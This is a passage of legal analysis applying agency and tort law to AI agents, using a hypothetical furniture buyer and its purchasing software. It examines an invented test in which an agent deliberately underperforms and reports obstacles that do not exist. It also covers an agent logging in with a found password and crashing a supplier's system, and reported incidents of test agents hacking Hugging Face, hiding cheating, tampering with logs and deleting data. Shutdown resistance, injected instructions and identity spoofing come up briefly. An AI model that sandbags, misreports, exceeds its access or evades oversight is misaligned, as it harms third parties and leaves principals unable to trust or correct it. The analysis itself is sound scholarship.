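Kolt suggests that the law could presume an AI agent disloyal unless the agent explains how its actions served the user. The model's own explanation would be weak evidence, like the confession in the PocketOS case. Brightdesk could rebut the presumption more convincingly by repeating a purchase with and without a payment from Tolland and showing that the choice of supplier stayed the same.

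A human contractor usually estimates the cost of a job in advance. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, tested whether AI agents can do the same. They gave eight models 500 programming tasks, ran each task four times and counted the tokens, which determine the bill. The most expensive run of a task used up to 30 times as many tokens as the cheapest, a figure Cheong and colleagues also report. For a given model and task, however, the most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest.

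Spending more did not reliably improve the result. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run of a task to the next cheapest, then levelled off. In the expensive runs, agents more often reopened and re-edited the same files. Models also spent more on the 100 tasks they all failed than on the 230 they all solved, perhaps because they had no reliable way to recognize a hopeless task and stop. A lawyer who kept billing for a hopeless claim without telling the client would probably breach the duty in section 8.11.

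When Bai and colleagues asked the models to predict their own token use, all of them underestimated it. The correlation between predicted and actual use was at most 0.39, where 1 would be perfect. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) describes a cheap preliminary test that can predict what a new programming task will cost, and finds that a more careful description can make some tasks much cheaper. With such a test, Brightdesk could give Hale an estimate even if the model could not produce a good one on its own.

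### Care

Section 8.08 requires the care, competence and diligence that agents normally use in similar circumstances. An agent who claims special skill must meet a higher standard. The duty presupposes that comparable agents exist, that a court can find out how they normally act, and that the agent in question performs consistently enough for a meaningful comparison.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured how consistently agents perform. They ran 165 general tasks, such as finding information on the web, and 26 customer-service tasks, such as changing a booking, five times each. They then measured whether the agent succeeded every time, failed every time or had mixed results. The published version covers 15 models, but Cheong and colleagues drew on an earlier version that covered 14.

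The consistency score for a task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds on four of five runs (*p* = 0.8) scores 0.36. An agent that succeeds on all five scores 1, but so does one that fails all five, because it is just as predictable, so the score has to be read alongside accuracy. Consistency was low across all the models, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones.

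This inconsistency would complicate a lawsuit over Hale's chairs. If Brightdesk gave the same software the same instruction six months later and it ordered 100, that would prove little, because a product that gets an order right four times in five will usually pass a single test. A court would need to know how the software behaved over many runs, and whether small changes in wording affected the result. Rabanser and colleagues found that some models performed well when a tool failed but did worse when the researchers rephrased the request without changing its meaning.

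They also found improvements that weaken Cheong and colleagues' general claim. Recent models broke far fewer of the rules in the customer-service tasks, such as the requirement to check a customer's identity, and their stated confidence matched their results more closely. Charging or refunding the wrong amount remained the most common violation.

Cheong and colleagues argue that AI agents lack the kind of professional baseline that licensing, malpractice cases and professional codes have created for surgeons and lawyers. This makes the duty harder to apply, but a court could compare Hale's software with a competent purchasing clerk or with similar products, and could consider Brightdesk's advertising. *Agents Aren't Agents* argues that providers who market their agents as able to do complex work are claiming advanced competence. Under the ordinary rule on special skills, such a claim should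 raise the standard for Brightdesk if it is the legal agent.

The amount of human supervision also matters. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that software that fails unpredictably on one task in ten can still be helpful if a person checks its work, but may be unacceptable if nobody does. A human clerk's competence is much less likely to become inadequate as soon as a manager stops checking.

### Obedience

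Under section 8.09, an agent must stay within its actual authority and follow the principal's lawful instructions, but it need not follow unlawful ones. Cheong and colleagues add that an agent who declines an instruction must tell the principal, because a principal who believes the work is under way cannot make other arrangements.

An agent can fulfill the duty only if it knows who the principal is. Language models process instructions and other text through the same system, so a sentence in a supplier's email can work like a command. According to Cheong and colleagues, one person in Shapira's study gained administrator access just by copying the owner's display name in a new chat channel. A forged message can fool a human clerk too, but a clerk who knows her manager's voice can call to check. Hale can reduce the risk by using the payment system, rather than the model, to determine whose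 instructions count.

AI agents also follow instructions they should refuse. Model developers train them to be both helpful and safe, but people have found ways to make helpfulness override safety. Cheong and colleagues point to lawsuits in which families allege that Character.AI's chatbots encouraged a minor to self-harm. These allegations are unproven and concern conversation rather than an agent exceeding its authority, so they are weak evidence about obedience in the legal sense.

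An agent's authority also limits whom it can bring in to help. Kolt explains that human agents can generally appoint a subagent only if they reasonably believe that the principal consents, or in an emergency when they cannot reach the principal. AI agents can start copies of themselves or other programs to do part of a job. If Hale's software gave the freight booking to a second AI agent, Hale might not know about the second agent, and stopping the first might not stop it. A human agent who appoints a subagent is responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct, but software cannot take on that responsibility.

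### Writing the duties into the product

Desai and Riedl draw a more constructive lesson from the same law. They think that the duties should serve as design specifications for people who build AI agents. An engineer does not need to settle whether software can be loyal in order to stop it from ranking suppliers by the commissions they pay. Hale could ask for specifications like these:

| Duty | Possible specification | How Hale could check |
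|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | A payment to Brightdesk must not change the choice of supplier | Compare the same purchase with and without a payment |
| Confidentiality | Order records go only to approved addresses | Try to send one elsewhere |
| Disclosure | The software reports a cancellation only after the supplier confirms it | Compare the reports with the suppliers' messages |
| Care | In 20 test runs, a routine order produces the right quantity at least 19 times | Repeat the test after each update |
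| Obedience | Only a manager who has signed in can raise the spending limit | Send a request under a manager's name from another account |

Specifications work best for problems that someone has foreseen. A ban on commissions would not cover Tolland giving Brightdesk free advertising, but a judge applying the duty of loyalty could treat the advertising as a secret benefit. The people who write the specifications may also have a conflict of interest, since Brightdesk would lose money by banning payments to itself. Hale is better protected if Brightdesk owes it an open-ended duty as well as supplying a product that passes the tests. However, Brightdesk's terms of service may narrow that duty. *Agents Aren't Agents* notes that providers' terms often limit customers' remedies.

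### Why pay works on a person

Economists usually explain a human agent's good behaviour by what the agent has to gain. In a simple version of the principal-agent model, a worker receives a fixed salary *a* plus a share *b* of the value she produces:

pay = *a* + *b* × output

Suppose each unit of effort produces one unit of output on average. Suppose also that each further unit is more tiring than the last, and that the burden of *e* units is equivalent to losing *e*²/2 in pay. The worker's average gain from the job is then *a* + *be* − *e*²/2. Working slightly harder raises her pay by *b* per unit of effort and her burden by *e* per unit. She keeps working harder until the two are equal, so she chooses *e* = *b*.

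| Worker's share of output (*b*) | Effort she chooses (*e*) | Output minus the cost of effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The salary *a* affects only whether she takes the job, not how much effort she chooses. Real employees on fixed salaries do work, because they want to keep their jobs or take pride in the result, but this version of the model leaves those motives out.

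A worker's output depends partly on luck, so if Hale gave her its whole value and charged her a fee to recover the cost, the worker would bear all the risk. If she dislikes risk, the best share to give her in the standard model is *b* = 1/(1 + *r*σ²), where *r* measures how much she dislikes it and σ² measures how much luck affects output. When *r*σ² is 1, she should receive half. The smaller share makes her income safer, but Hale gets less effort from her.

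### Why it does not work on software

To apply the model to software, suppose that each dollar of pay is worth *v* to the agent, which then chooses *e* = *vb*. For a worker who values money at face value, *v* is 1 and *e* = *b*, as before. Software gets no benefit from pay, so *v* is 0 and the bonus rate *b* has no effect, however high Hale sets it.

Taken literally, the formula also predicts that software will do no work. That is wrong because software does not bear the cost of effort either. Hale pays for the tokens, and a computer program does not get tired. The software therefore has neither pay nor tiredness to weigh, so the model makes no prediction about its effort. Kolt quotes an article on legal remedies in which Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey write that robots "will maximize whatever they are programmed to maximize."

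Training serves some of the purposes that wages serve for people. A developer scores a model's attempts at a task and adjusts the model so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely in later jobs. Developers call the score a reward, but the model does not earn and spend it as a person would a wage. Corvid chooses the rewards before Hale places an order, so Hale cannot offer a larger one for an important purchase.

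In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that when an employer can measure only some parts of a job, strong bonuses for those parts can draw effort away from the rest. Similarly, rewarding an AI agent in training for completing purchases quickly could produce an agent that completes purchases it should have questioned.

Permissions and shutdown replace other parts of an employer's power. A $20,000 spending limit restricts the damage from a bad decision, whatever caused it, but does not make the software choose better chairs. Shutting the software down prevents further mistakes. The threat of losing her job also discourages a human clerk from making mistakes in the first place, but Hale's software has no income to lose.

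Pay can still motivate the companies. Hale could give Brightdesk a share of any savings on its purchases, which would put Brightdesk in the worker's place in the model. The effect might be small, because Brightdesk builds one product for many customers and a bonus from Hale would pay for little extra engineering. The usual way of charging for AI can even reward inefficiency. If Brightdesk earns a margin on every token, it makes more money when its software rereads the same file ten times, just as a lawyer paid by the hour makes more by working slowly.

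### Monitoring and penalties

Kolt argues that incentives, monitoring and enforcement are all weaker when the agent is software. Giving the software its own financial interest is one way to try to restore the incentives, but Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver's objection that this would create "the very conflicts of interest that agency law tries to solve." A purchasing agent with its own financial interest would have an incentive to take Tolland's $2,000.

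Kolt also thinks that incentives often address the wrong problem, because human agents cause harm when they lack the motivation to serve the principal, while AI agents more often lack the competence. The reliability results support this, since a bonus would not make an inconsistent model consistent. The sponsored flight results fit less well. Those models could compare two prices, but they recommended the expensive flight because someone other than the customer had suggested it.

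Human experts are already difficult to monitor because the people who hire them often lack their skills. AI agents are harder to monitor because they also work faster and do more. If Hale's software compares 10,000 offers in an hour, a manager who spends one minute on each would need more than four working weeks to check them. A business could use other AI agents as monitors, but Kolt regards this as promising but risky, since the monitors can fail in the same ways and may lead people to trust the system more. Someone must also still act on the problems that monitoring finds.

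The usual responses to a human agent's misconduct are dismissal, legal penalties and damage to the agent's reputation. A business can also dismiss software, but doing so may be expensive if the business depends on it. Kolt also cites research on whether advanced agents might resist being shut down. Fines, prison and disgrace do not affect software that does not value money, freedom or its reputation. Designing software to value its freedom would give it a reason to resist shutdown, one of the few remaining controls.

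Kolt acknowledges in a footnote that companies pose a similar difficulty, since they cannot go to prison either. Companies still respond to penalties because the people who run and own them do. A developer may care a great deal about its reputation and train its AI agent accordingly, so penalties can influence software indirectly. How well that works depends on who has to pay when the software causes harm.

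### When software does less than it can

In the economic model, a worker who does less than she could is shirking. Software might appear to shirk too. Suppose Brightdesk tests its agent on 200 equally difficult searches for suppliers, describing half as work for a furniture shop and half as work for a tobacco company.

In this invented test, the agent completes 60 of the 100 furniture searches but only 40 of the 100 tobacco searches. For some of the unfinished searches, it reports obstacles that did not exist.

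The searches are equally difficult, so a lack of skill would not easily explain the gap. Kolt's contrast between human motivation and machine competence might therefore not cover every case. But the agent also leaves 40 furniture searches unfinished, so the result would not show that it could have completed all the tobacco searches if it had tried.

The result also would not show that the agent wanted to save effort, as a shirking worker does, because an agent has no leisure to gain. A closer human comparison might be an employee who disapproves of a project and quietly does it badly. Even that could overstate the agent's motives, since training could have linked certain descriptions of work with poorer performance without giving the agent anything like an employee's reasons.

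Under agency law, the false reports would matter more than the motive. A human agent with serious objections can refuse or resign, but has to tell the principal. Pretending to have met an obstacle would breach the duty of disclosure even if the agent's objections were sound.

A larger bonus would not close the gap. Brightdesk gives the agent equivalent tasks under two descriptions, so it can at least measure the gap. Hale normally places each order once, under one description, so it would have no second result to compare. Hale would also know less than Brightdesk about the agent's standing instructions and less than Corvid about the model's training.

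## An employer's liability for wrongs done at work

Suppose Hale tells its purchasing software to get the best price on oak chairs. The software finds an old email containing a password for Tolland's private stock system, logs in to see what other customers pay, and crashes the system with an enormous search. Tolland loses two days of orders. Tolland cannot sue for breach of contract, because it never agreed to any of this, so it needs a claim in tort. If a human clerk had done this, Tolland would probably rely on vicarious liability.

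### The rule for human employees

Section 7.07 of the 2006 Restatement makes an employer liable for "a tort committed by its employee acting within the scope of employment". Against Hale, Tolland would have to show that:

1. The clerk was Hale's employee, which depends mainly on Hale's right to control how she worked.
2. She committed a tort. American courts have treated unauthorized use of a computer system, if it causes damage, as a trespass to the owner's property.
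3. She acted within the scope of her employment. An employee does so when she performs assigned work or does something else under the employer's control. Her act is outside the scope if it belongs to a separate series of actions "not intended by the employee to serve any purpose of the employer".

Hale would probably have to pay because the clerk was trying to get it a lower price. It might have to pay even if a manager had told her never to touch a supplier's systems. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company*, an English case of 1862, a bus driver blocked a rival's bus and overturned it. His employer had forbidden drivers to obstruct other buses, but it was still liable because he had been competing for passengers on its behalf. If Hale's clerk had used the password to steal from Tolland to pay her own debts, Hale would have a much better defence. The clerk would be liable in both cases.

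Some courts pay less attention to the employee's purpose. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a Coast Guard ship was in a floating drydock in Brooklyn for repairs. A seaman named Lane came back drunk from shore leave and, while crossing the drydock, turned some wheels that controlled its valves. Water entered the tanks on one side, the ship slid off its supports and part of the drydock sank.

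Lane's act did nothing for the Coast Guard, but a federal appeals court held the government liable. Judge Henry Friendly rejected the motive test and held that an enterprise must answer for accidents that are "characteristic of its activities". Sailors living on a ship go ashore, drink and come back across the dock, so the risk arose from having a crew live aboard. If Lane had set fire to the bar where he had been drinking, the government would not have been liable. The 2006 Restatement nevertheless kept a test based on the employee's purpose.

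Lawyers usually justify vicarious liability by pointing to control, benefit and loss-spreading. An employer can prevent accidents by training and supervising its staff. It profits from their work, so it should also bear the costs. It can insure against those costs or pass them on in its prices, while most employees could not pay a large award. Friendly relied on fairness in *Bushey*. He doubted that prevention could justify the result, since a drydock owner who had to bear the loss might put locks on the valves. Hale could make a similar point, because Tolland could have changed its old password.

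### Diamantis's employed algorithms

In *Employed Algorithms* (2022), the law professor Mihailis Diamantis proposed treating some software as a corporate employee when deciding liability. An algorithm would count as "employed" if a corporation exercises substantial control over it and benefits substantially from it. The corporation would then be liable for the algorithm's civil and criminal harms as if a human employee had caused them. Diamantis worried that businesses could reduce their liability by replacing employees with software, and thought some were already doing so.

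His two conditions correspond to control and benefit, two of the usual reasons for vicarious liability. They also avoid questions that make little sense for software, such as whether it earns wages or has agreed to the job. Hale benefits from cheaper chairs. It shares control of the software with Brightdesk and Corvid, which also profit from it, so Diamantis's definition might make all three companies employers.

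Yao instead compares a user who gives an AI agent a goal and lets it choose the method to the customer of an independent contractor, who is generally not liable for the contractor's torts. Yao cites the case of Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship that cost 24,000 Swiss francs. Yao would look first at the companies that let the agent make such a commitment without a spending cap or a confirmation step.

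The contractor comparison suits a private user who types one sentence and leaves the software to work unsupervised. It is less convincing for a business that can watch each step and change the instructions halfway through, even if it seldom does. A contractor also runs a separate business that an injured person can sue. Treating Hale's software as a contractor would excuse Hale and leave Tolland with no contractor to sue.

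*Vicarious Liability for AI* (Diamantis, 2023) later set out general criteria for judging such proposals: whether they would produce good outcomes, whether lawmakers or courts could realistically adopt them, and whether they would advance programming values such as explainability. Diamantis concluded that most available models failed, though he thought their failures could help in finding a better one. The employed algorithm does fairly well on adoption, because plaintiffs could use rules that judges already know. It seems weaker on explainability, because a company that must pay regardless of why the software behaved as it did has no legal need to explain that behaviour.

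### Whether software can commit a tort

If a court treated the software as Hale's employee, Tolland would still have to show that the software had committed a tort. Software owes no duty of care, so it cannot breach one.

An employer can be liable even when the injured person cannot sue the employee, so being unable to sue software would not by itself rule out the employer's liability. In *Schubert v. August Schubert Wagon Co.* (1928), a husband injured his wife while driving for his employer. Spouses in New York could not then sue each other for such injuries, but the state's highest court let her sue the employer. Judge Cardozo reasoned that the husband's immunity did not make his driving lawful. The case helps Tolland only partly. The husband had acted wrongfully and was merely immune from a lawsuit, whereas software has no duty that would make its conduct wrongful, so a court would have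 to judge it as if it had one.

Judges could do that quite easily for negligence, which compares conduct with what a reasonable person would have done and does not require a guilty mind. But they would still need a standard of comparison. A careful clerk would know that finding a password in an old email did not give them permission to use it. A typical purchasing program might not, but it might catch arithmetic errors that most clerks miss. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan's 2026 article in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, includes this "baseline problem" in a critique of vicarious liability for AI.

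Torts that depend on a state of mind are harder to apply to AI agents. Fraud usually requires someone who knows that a statement is false or does not care whether it is true. Trespass requires only an intention to enter or use the property, so a court might infer that intention from the login, much as Gervais and Nay would infer an AI system's intent from its conduct.

Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* considers a small trading firm whose AI agent buys and sells securities when its human traders are unavailable. A corporation can be criminally liable for what an employee does for it at work, but only if specific employees had wrongful intent. If the agent makes an illegal trade overnight, there may be no employee with the necessary intent.

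### Scope of employment without a private life

Cheong and colleagues object that the scope-of-employment test does not carry over to AI agents, and the wording of section 7.07 gives them a good argument. A human employee has interests of her own, so a court can ask whether she was working for her employer or for herself. Asking about software's purpose can produce opposite answers. If software has no intentions, nothing it does is "intended" to serve Hale, which suggests that all its mistakes could be outside the scope. But it also has no purposes of its own, which suggests that none of its mistakes are outside the scope.

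*How to Count AIs* (2026) cites the rule in the Restatement of 1958, under which an employee can leave the scope of employment in three ways: by doing a different kind of thing from the authorized work, by acting well outside the permitted time or place, or by having too little intention of serving the employer. A court could apply the first two tests to software without considering motive.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests replacing the test with whether the act was within the agent's "configured scope". Its example is *State Bank of India v. Shyama Devi* (1978), in which a customer gave money to a bank employee she knew, who kept it instead of depositing it. India's Supreme Court held that the fraud was outside the course of his employment because she had relied on him as a friend, not as the bank's representative. An AI agent has no personal relationships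 outside work, so its configuration would have to define the scope of its work.

A configuration can include written instructions and technical permissions, and the two may conflict. In *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, Brinsa (2026) treats instructions and access as separate layers of authority and points out that the PocketOS agent broke its written rules but never exceeded its access.

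If written instructions set the limit, a deployer could avoid liability by adding "never harm anyone" to the system prompt. The court in *Limpus* refused to let a bus company avoid liability in much the same way. Permissions are a better guide to what the deployer made possible, but they can set the limit too broadly. An agent might have access to everything on a computer, and an engineer's mistake might give it access to things that nobody meant it to touch.

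Courts call a small departure from assigned work a detour and a major one a frolic, and an employer is not vicariously liable for a frolic. Yao argues that an AI agent is on a "computational frolic" when it replaces the user's goal with another one. The user's vicarious liability would then end, and the developer would face strict product liability. To identify a frolic, Yao would check the agent's logs for a chain of steps connecting the user's goal to the harmful act. The Davos sponsorship was not a frolic by this test, because it was a way of getting Heyneman into the event, although nobody had authorized it. A companion chatbot that begins encouraging self-harm is on a frolic, because no such chain connects the encouragement to anything the user wanted.

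Looking for a chain in the logs is more practical than looking for the software's motive, but Yao's conclusion from this is harder to accept. An employee on a frolic is acting for herself, so it is fair to sue her and not her employer. Software that drifts from its goal is not acting for itself, and the deployer may still have chosen to run it unsupervised.

The tests lead to different results for the software that broke into Tolland's system:

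| Test | What a court would ask | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 Restatement | Was the act part of an independent course of conduct not meant to serve Hale? | Unclear, because software has no intentions in the usual legal sense |
| 1958 Restatement | Was it different in kind from authorized work, or far outside the permitted time and place? | Possibly outside, since Hale authorized buying and not entering private systems |
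| *Bushey* | Was the accident characteristic of Hale's activities? | Probably inside if purchasing agents are known to use credentials they find |
| Configured scope | Did the instructions and permissions allow it? | Depends on which of them the court follows |
| Yao's logs | Does a chain of steps connect it to Hale's goal? | Inside, because the software was looking for a lower price |

*Bushey* is the easiest of the traditional tests to apply to software because it did not depend on why Lane acted. It answers part of Cheong and colleagues' objection, but it would also bring nearly everything an AI agent does within the scope of employment, because strange errors are as characteristic of AI agents as drunken sailors were of a crewed ship.

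Hale might still avoid liability in two kinds of cases. In the first, an outsider takes over the software, as when a thief steals Hale's login and buys goods for himself. A forged instruction in a supplier's email is less likely to excuse Hale, because a human clerk who believes a swindler is usually still doing her job. In the second, a member of staff uses the software for private purposes. If a Hale employee told it to harass a former partner, a court could ask only whether the employee was on a frolic.

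A business that replaced its clerk with software would therefore lose most of the protection that employers get when a wrong arises from an employee's private life. That may be fair, since software has no private life to create the risk, but the rule would come close to strict liability for using AI. A court that adopted it should recognize how far it departs from the rule for human employees.

### Claims that need no employee

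Tolland could instead sue Hale for Hale's own negligence. Under section 7.05 of the 2006 Restatement, a principal can be liable for carelessness in selecting, training, retaining or supervising an agent. Section 213 of the 1958 version was broader. It covered "improper or ambiguous orders", as well as the careless use of "improper persons or instrumentalities" in risky work, so a court following it would not have to decide whether the software was a person or a tool.

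Tolland might argue that Hale chose software with a record of using other people's passwords, or told it to find the best price without setting limits. It might also argue that Hale left the password where the software could read it and never checked the logs. Hale could answer that it had bought a reputable product, restricted the software's access and reviewed its work. If a jury believed Hale, Tolland would lose this claim even though the software had crashed Tolland's system.

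Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin took another approach in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), arguing that the law should judge AI by objective standards because it cannot rely on AI's intentions. Courts already do this with people in some situations, such as by presuming that they intend the reasonably foreseeable consequences of their actions. The people and companies that design and use AI would be responsible for meeting the standard, and a business could not lower the level of care it owed by replacing a human agent with software.

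For Tolland, that principle might mean comparing the login with what a careful clerk would have done. The result could be close to vicarious liability, because Hale might fall below the standard even if its managers had been careful. A court could instead use an objective standard only to ask whether Hale had taken reasonable steps to reduce a known risk, in which case Hale's precautions would matter. Ayres and Balkin's work is most useful for avoiding arguments about a machine's mind, but a court would still have to decide whose conduct to measure.

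Ramakrishnan would keep negligence as the main basis for liability but make it easier to prove against the developers of general-purpose AI models. Product liability law already lets a plaintiff use some malfunctions as evidence of a defect, and he would apply a similar rule to negligence. If a model behaved in a way closely analogous to an intentional tort or a crime, or clearly fell short of legitimate expectations of safety, the plaintiff could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. The jury could still find that the developer had been careful.

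Courts already let juries infer negligence from certain accidents, such as a barrel falling out of a warehouse window, because such things do not usually happen when people take care. That inference is weaker for language models, which sometimes fail in unexpected ways despite extensive testing. Under Ramakrishnan's proposal, Tolland would not have to find a mistake in Corvid's training process. Applying the same rule to Hale would extend it further, since Hale did not train the model.

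Ramakrishnan also proposes widening the duty of care to cover some economic and emotional injuries. This could matter to Tolland as much as the rule on malfunctions. American negligence law often does not compensate financial losses, such as lost orders, that occur without injury or property damage. He would allow compensation when a model caused such losses by behaving much like a serious human wrongdoer.

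The choice between negligence and vicarious liability also affects whether a business should use the software at all. *How to Count AIs* argues that making a human principal pay does not deter harm that would have been impracticable to prevent. Liability would not lead the principal to take more precautions in such cases, but it could lead the principal to stop using the software.

Suppose the software saves Hale $10,000 a year and causes $15,000 a year of harm to other people that no reasonable precaution could prevent. If Hale is careful, it owes nothing in negligence, so it keeps using the software, and society loses $5,000 a year. Under vicarious liability, Hale would owe $15,000 a year and would stop using it. But if the software also saved Hale's customers $8,000 a year, its total benefits of $18,000 would exceed the harm by $3,000, and vicarious liability would still lead Hale to stop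 using it. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly because it takes better account of benefits to others.

### Models that broke into companies during tests

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Senate testimony reported by Liu (2026) in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity evaluation, and about 700 took part in the break-in. The witness, Chris Painter of the research nonprofit METR, said that the agents had also found ways to cheat on the tests and spent days trying to hide it. Anthropic's models breached other organizations during tests too, as Stan (2026) reported in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*

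Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told senators to replace "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on OpenAI's tests. He said the result "would read like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt", as quoted in CyberScoop's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026).

Imagining a human employee in the AI agent's place works well for a civil claim based on vicarious liability. A human security tester who attacked the wrong company while trying to pass an assigned test would be doing the right type of work for the employer's purposes, but in the wrong place. Cheating to get a better score would not necessarily put the tester outside the scope of employment, because employees who break rules to meet their targets are often still within it. But the comparison assumes an employee who can commit a tort or form a criminal intent, and software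 can do neither.

That omission matters especially under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking statute. Prosecutors must prove intentional access without authorization, and CyberScoop found no suggestion that anyone at the AI companies had asked the agents to attack outsiders. Leonard Bailey, who formerly led a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, would not base charges on the current statute.

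The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) argues that a company could face liability under a part of the Act that mentions recklessness if it disabled a model's safeguards while leaving it connected to outside networks. But that provision applies recklessness to the damage and still requires the access to be intentional. Turning off safeguards may be reckless without being intentional access to Hugging Face's computers.

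Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer quoted by CyberScoop, thinks the first company whose agents did this could say it had not known they could, but later companies could not. A company that has read about the Hugging Face break-in would find it hard to call the next one unforeseeable, which supports a claim of negligence. The argument is weaker for intent, because knowing that something might happen is different from knowing that it will happen in a particular test.

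How a company sets up its tests may be enough to show carelessness. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic reported that it had told its models they were in a simulation when a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. A victim could base an ordinary negligence claim on that mistake without proving anything about the models' intentions. The victim would still have to prove its losses and overcome any limit on recovering purely financial losses.

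No court has settled these questions. On September 29, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. Liu reports that the group wants an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and is not seeking damages. OpenAI says the lawsuit has no merit. Senator Josh Hawley has called for legislation to make technology companies liable for their agents' attacks, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Ohm asked lawmakers to consider strict liability when AI agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure.

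Ramakrishnan warns that greater liability may also discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. A company has a legal reason to publish less if each published incident makes it easier to argue that the next one was foreseeable.

### Whether "the AI acted on its own" is a defence

A defendant can sometimes escape liability by showing that an independent event broke the connection between its carelessness and the harm. The event is usually another person's deliberate act or an extraordinary natural event. Diamantis describes algorithms as "trainable artifacts with 'off' switches", rather than people or natural phenomena. It would be odd for a company to train or deploy an algorithm, leave it running and then treat its behaviour as an independent event.

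Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, rejected the idea at a Reuters event on September 25, 2026. He said that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody would ask "what do we do about the tool?" Ferguson was speaking about enforcement and did not create a legal rule. Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* quotes the remark and cites reports that the FTC is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR over the recent incidents.

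His comparison is easiest to apply when the tool follows someone's instructions. Brinsa reports Ferguson's claim that audit trails had shown supposedly uncontrolled systems following their instructions, but notes that the PocketOS deletion does not fit this pattern. The company that gave that agent access may still be at fault for making the deletion possible, even though it did not order it.

Logs may not settle what happened, either. Painter said that the agents in OpenAI's evaluation had tried to interfere with the logs. Yao would let courts draw conclusions against a company whose logs were missing or selective. This would encourage companies to store logs where an agent could not change them.

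Since January 1, 2026, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, enacted through AB 316, has barred a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The rule covers Hale, Brightdesk and Corvid.

The California Senate Rules Committee's analysis of *AB 316* (2025) identified no defendant who had won with this argument, and its example of an attempt was Air Canada's failed argument in *Moffatt*. The statute therefore blocks an argument that was already weak. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's office called the statute "a simple but powerful guardrail" in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025). The statute's effect on an ordinary lawsuit may be modest, because it creates no new claim and does not make anyone vicariously liable. Tolland would still have to prove negligence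 or another tort.

TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill because they feared it would keep out evidence about how an AI system had contributed to an accident. The final text expressly allows evidence about causation and foreseeability. Hale could not tell a California court that its software, and not Hale, broke into Tolland's system, but it could still argue that no reasonable business would have expected purchasing software to use a password from an old email. The two arguments differ only slightly, and the foreseeability argument is harder to make after the 2026 incidents.

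The statute also lets a defendant present evidence that another person or company was at fault. Hale could argue that Brightdesk should have stopped the software from using passwords it found, and Brightdesk could argue that Corvid should have trained the model not to try using them.

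## Lent workers and lent AI agents

Hale, Brightdesk and Corvid each had some power over the software that broke into Tolland's stock system, so each can argue that another was in charge of it. Businesses have made this argument about human workers since at least 1826, when English judges considered who should pay after a driver hired out with a pair of horses injured someone else's horse. Lawyers call an employee whom one employer lends to another a borrowed servant.

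These cases help with AI only if a court will treat software like an employee when deciding who is liable, as Diamantis proposes. If it does, they offer a way to choose among the three companies, or to hold several of them liable. They also partly answer Cheong and colleagues, who object that trainers, hosts, application developers and users jointly shape an AI agent's behaviour, which doesn't fit the two-party relationship that agency law presupposes. Judges have already had to decide cases that don't fit it, such as those of crane drivers with two bosses.

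### A winch operator and a whistle

The main American authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's *The Standard Oil Company v. Anderson* (1909). Standard Oil had hired a stevedore (a contractor who loads ships) named Torrence to load cases of oil onto the *Susquehanna*. Torrence's crew did everything except run the steam winch that lifted the cases off the dock. Standard Oil owned the winch, paid its operator and alone could dismiss him, and Torrence paid Standard Oil $1.50 a thousand for the hoisting. The winch was about fifty feet from the hatch, and its operator could not tell from there when to lift or lower, so one of Torrence's men on deck signalled with a whistle. The operator lowered a load before the signal came, and it hit Anderson, a longshoreman working for Torrence in the hold.

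Standard Oil argued that the operator had become Torrence's servant for this job. Justice William Moody, writing for the Court, disagreed. If a company supplies workers and puts them under someone else's exclusive control, the borrower is liable for their carelessness. But if the company agrees to do part of a job itself with its own workers, it stays liable even though another business benefits. Standard Oil had sold Torrence a hoisting service, and the operator who provided it remained Standard Oil's servant. Blowing the whistle was "not the giving of orders, but of information", since people who do different parts of one job have to coordinate.

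Moody compared this with two English cases in which the borrower was the employer. In one, a shipowner let a stevedore use some of the ship's sailors for unloading. The stevedore did not have to take them, and he chose and supervised their work. In the other, a mine owner provided an engine and an engineer to a contractor who was sinking a shaft, on the understanding that the contractor would control both.

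A Massachusetts case went the other way. A haulage business supplied a horse, wagon and driver to an electric light company, which told the driver each day where to go and what to do. Oliver Wendell Holmes, then the state's chief justice, wrote that these directions only identified the work the driver's own employer had agreed to do, and did not make the driver "a voluntary subject of a new sovereign".

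### A crane driver and a hire contract

The House of Lords took a similar view in 1946 in *Mersey Docks and Harbour Board v Coggins and Griffith (Liverpool) Ltd*. The harbour board had hired out a crane and its driver to a firm of stevedores. The stevedores told the driver what to move, but not how to work the crane. When his careless driving injured a worker, the board had to pay.

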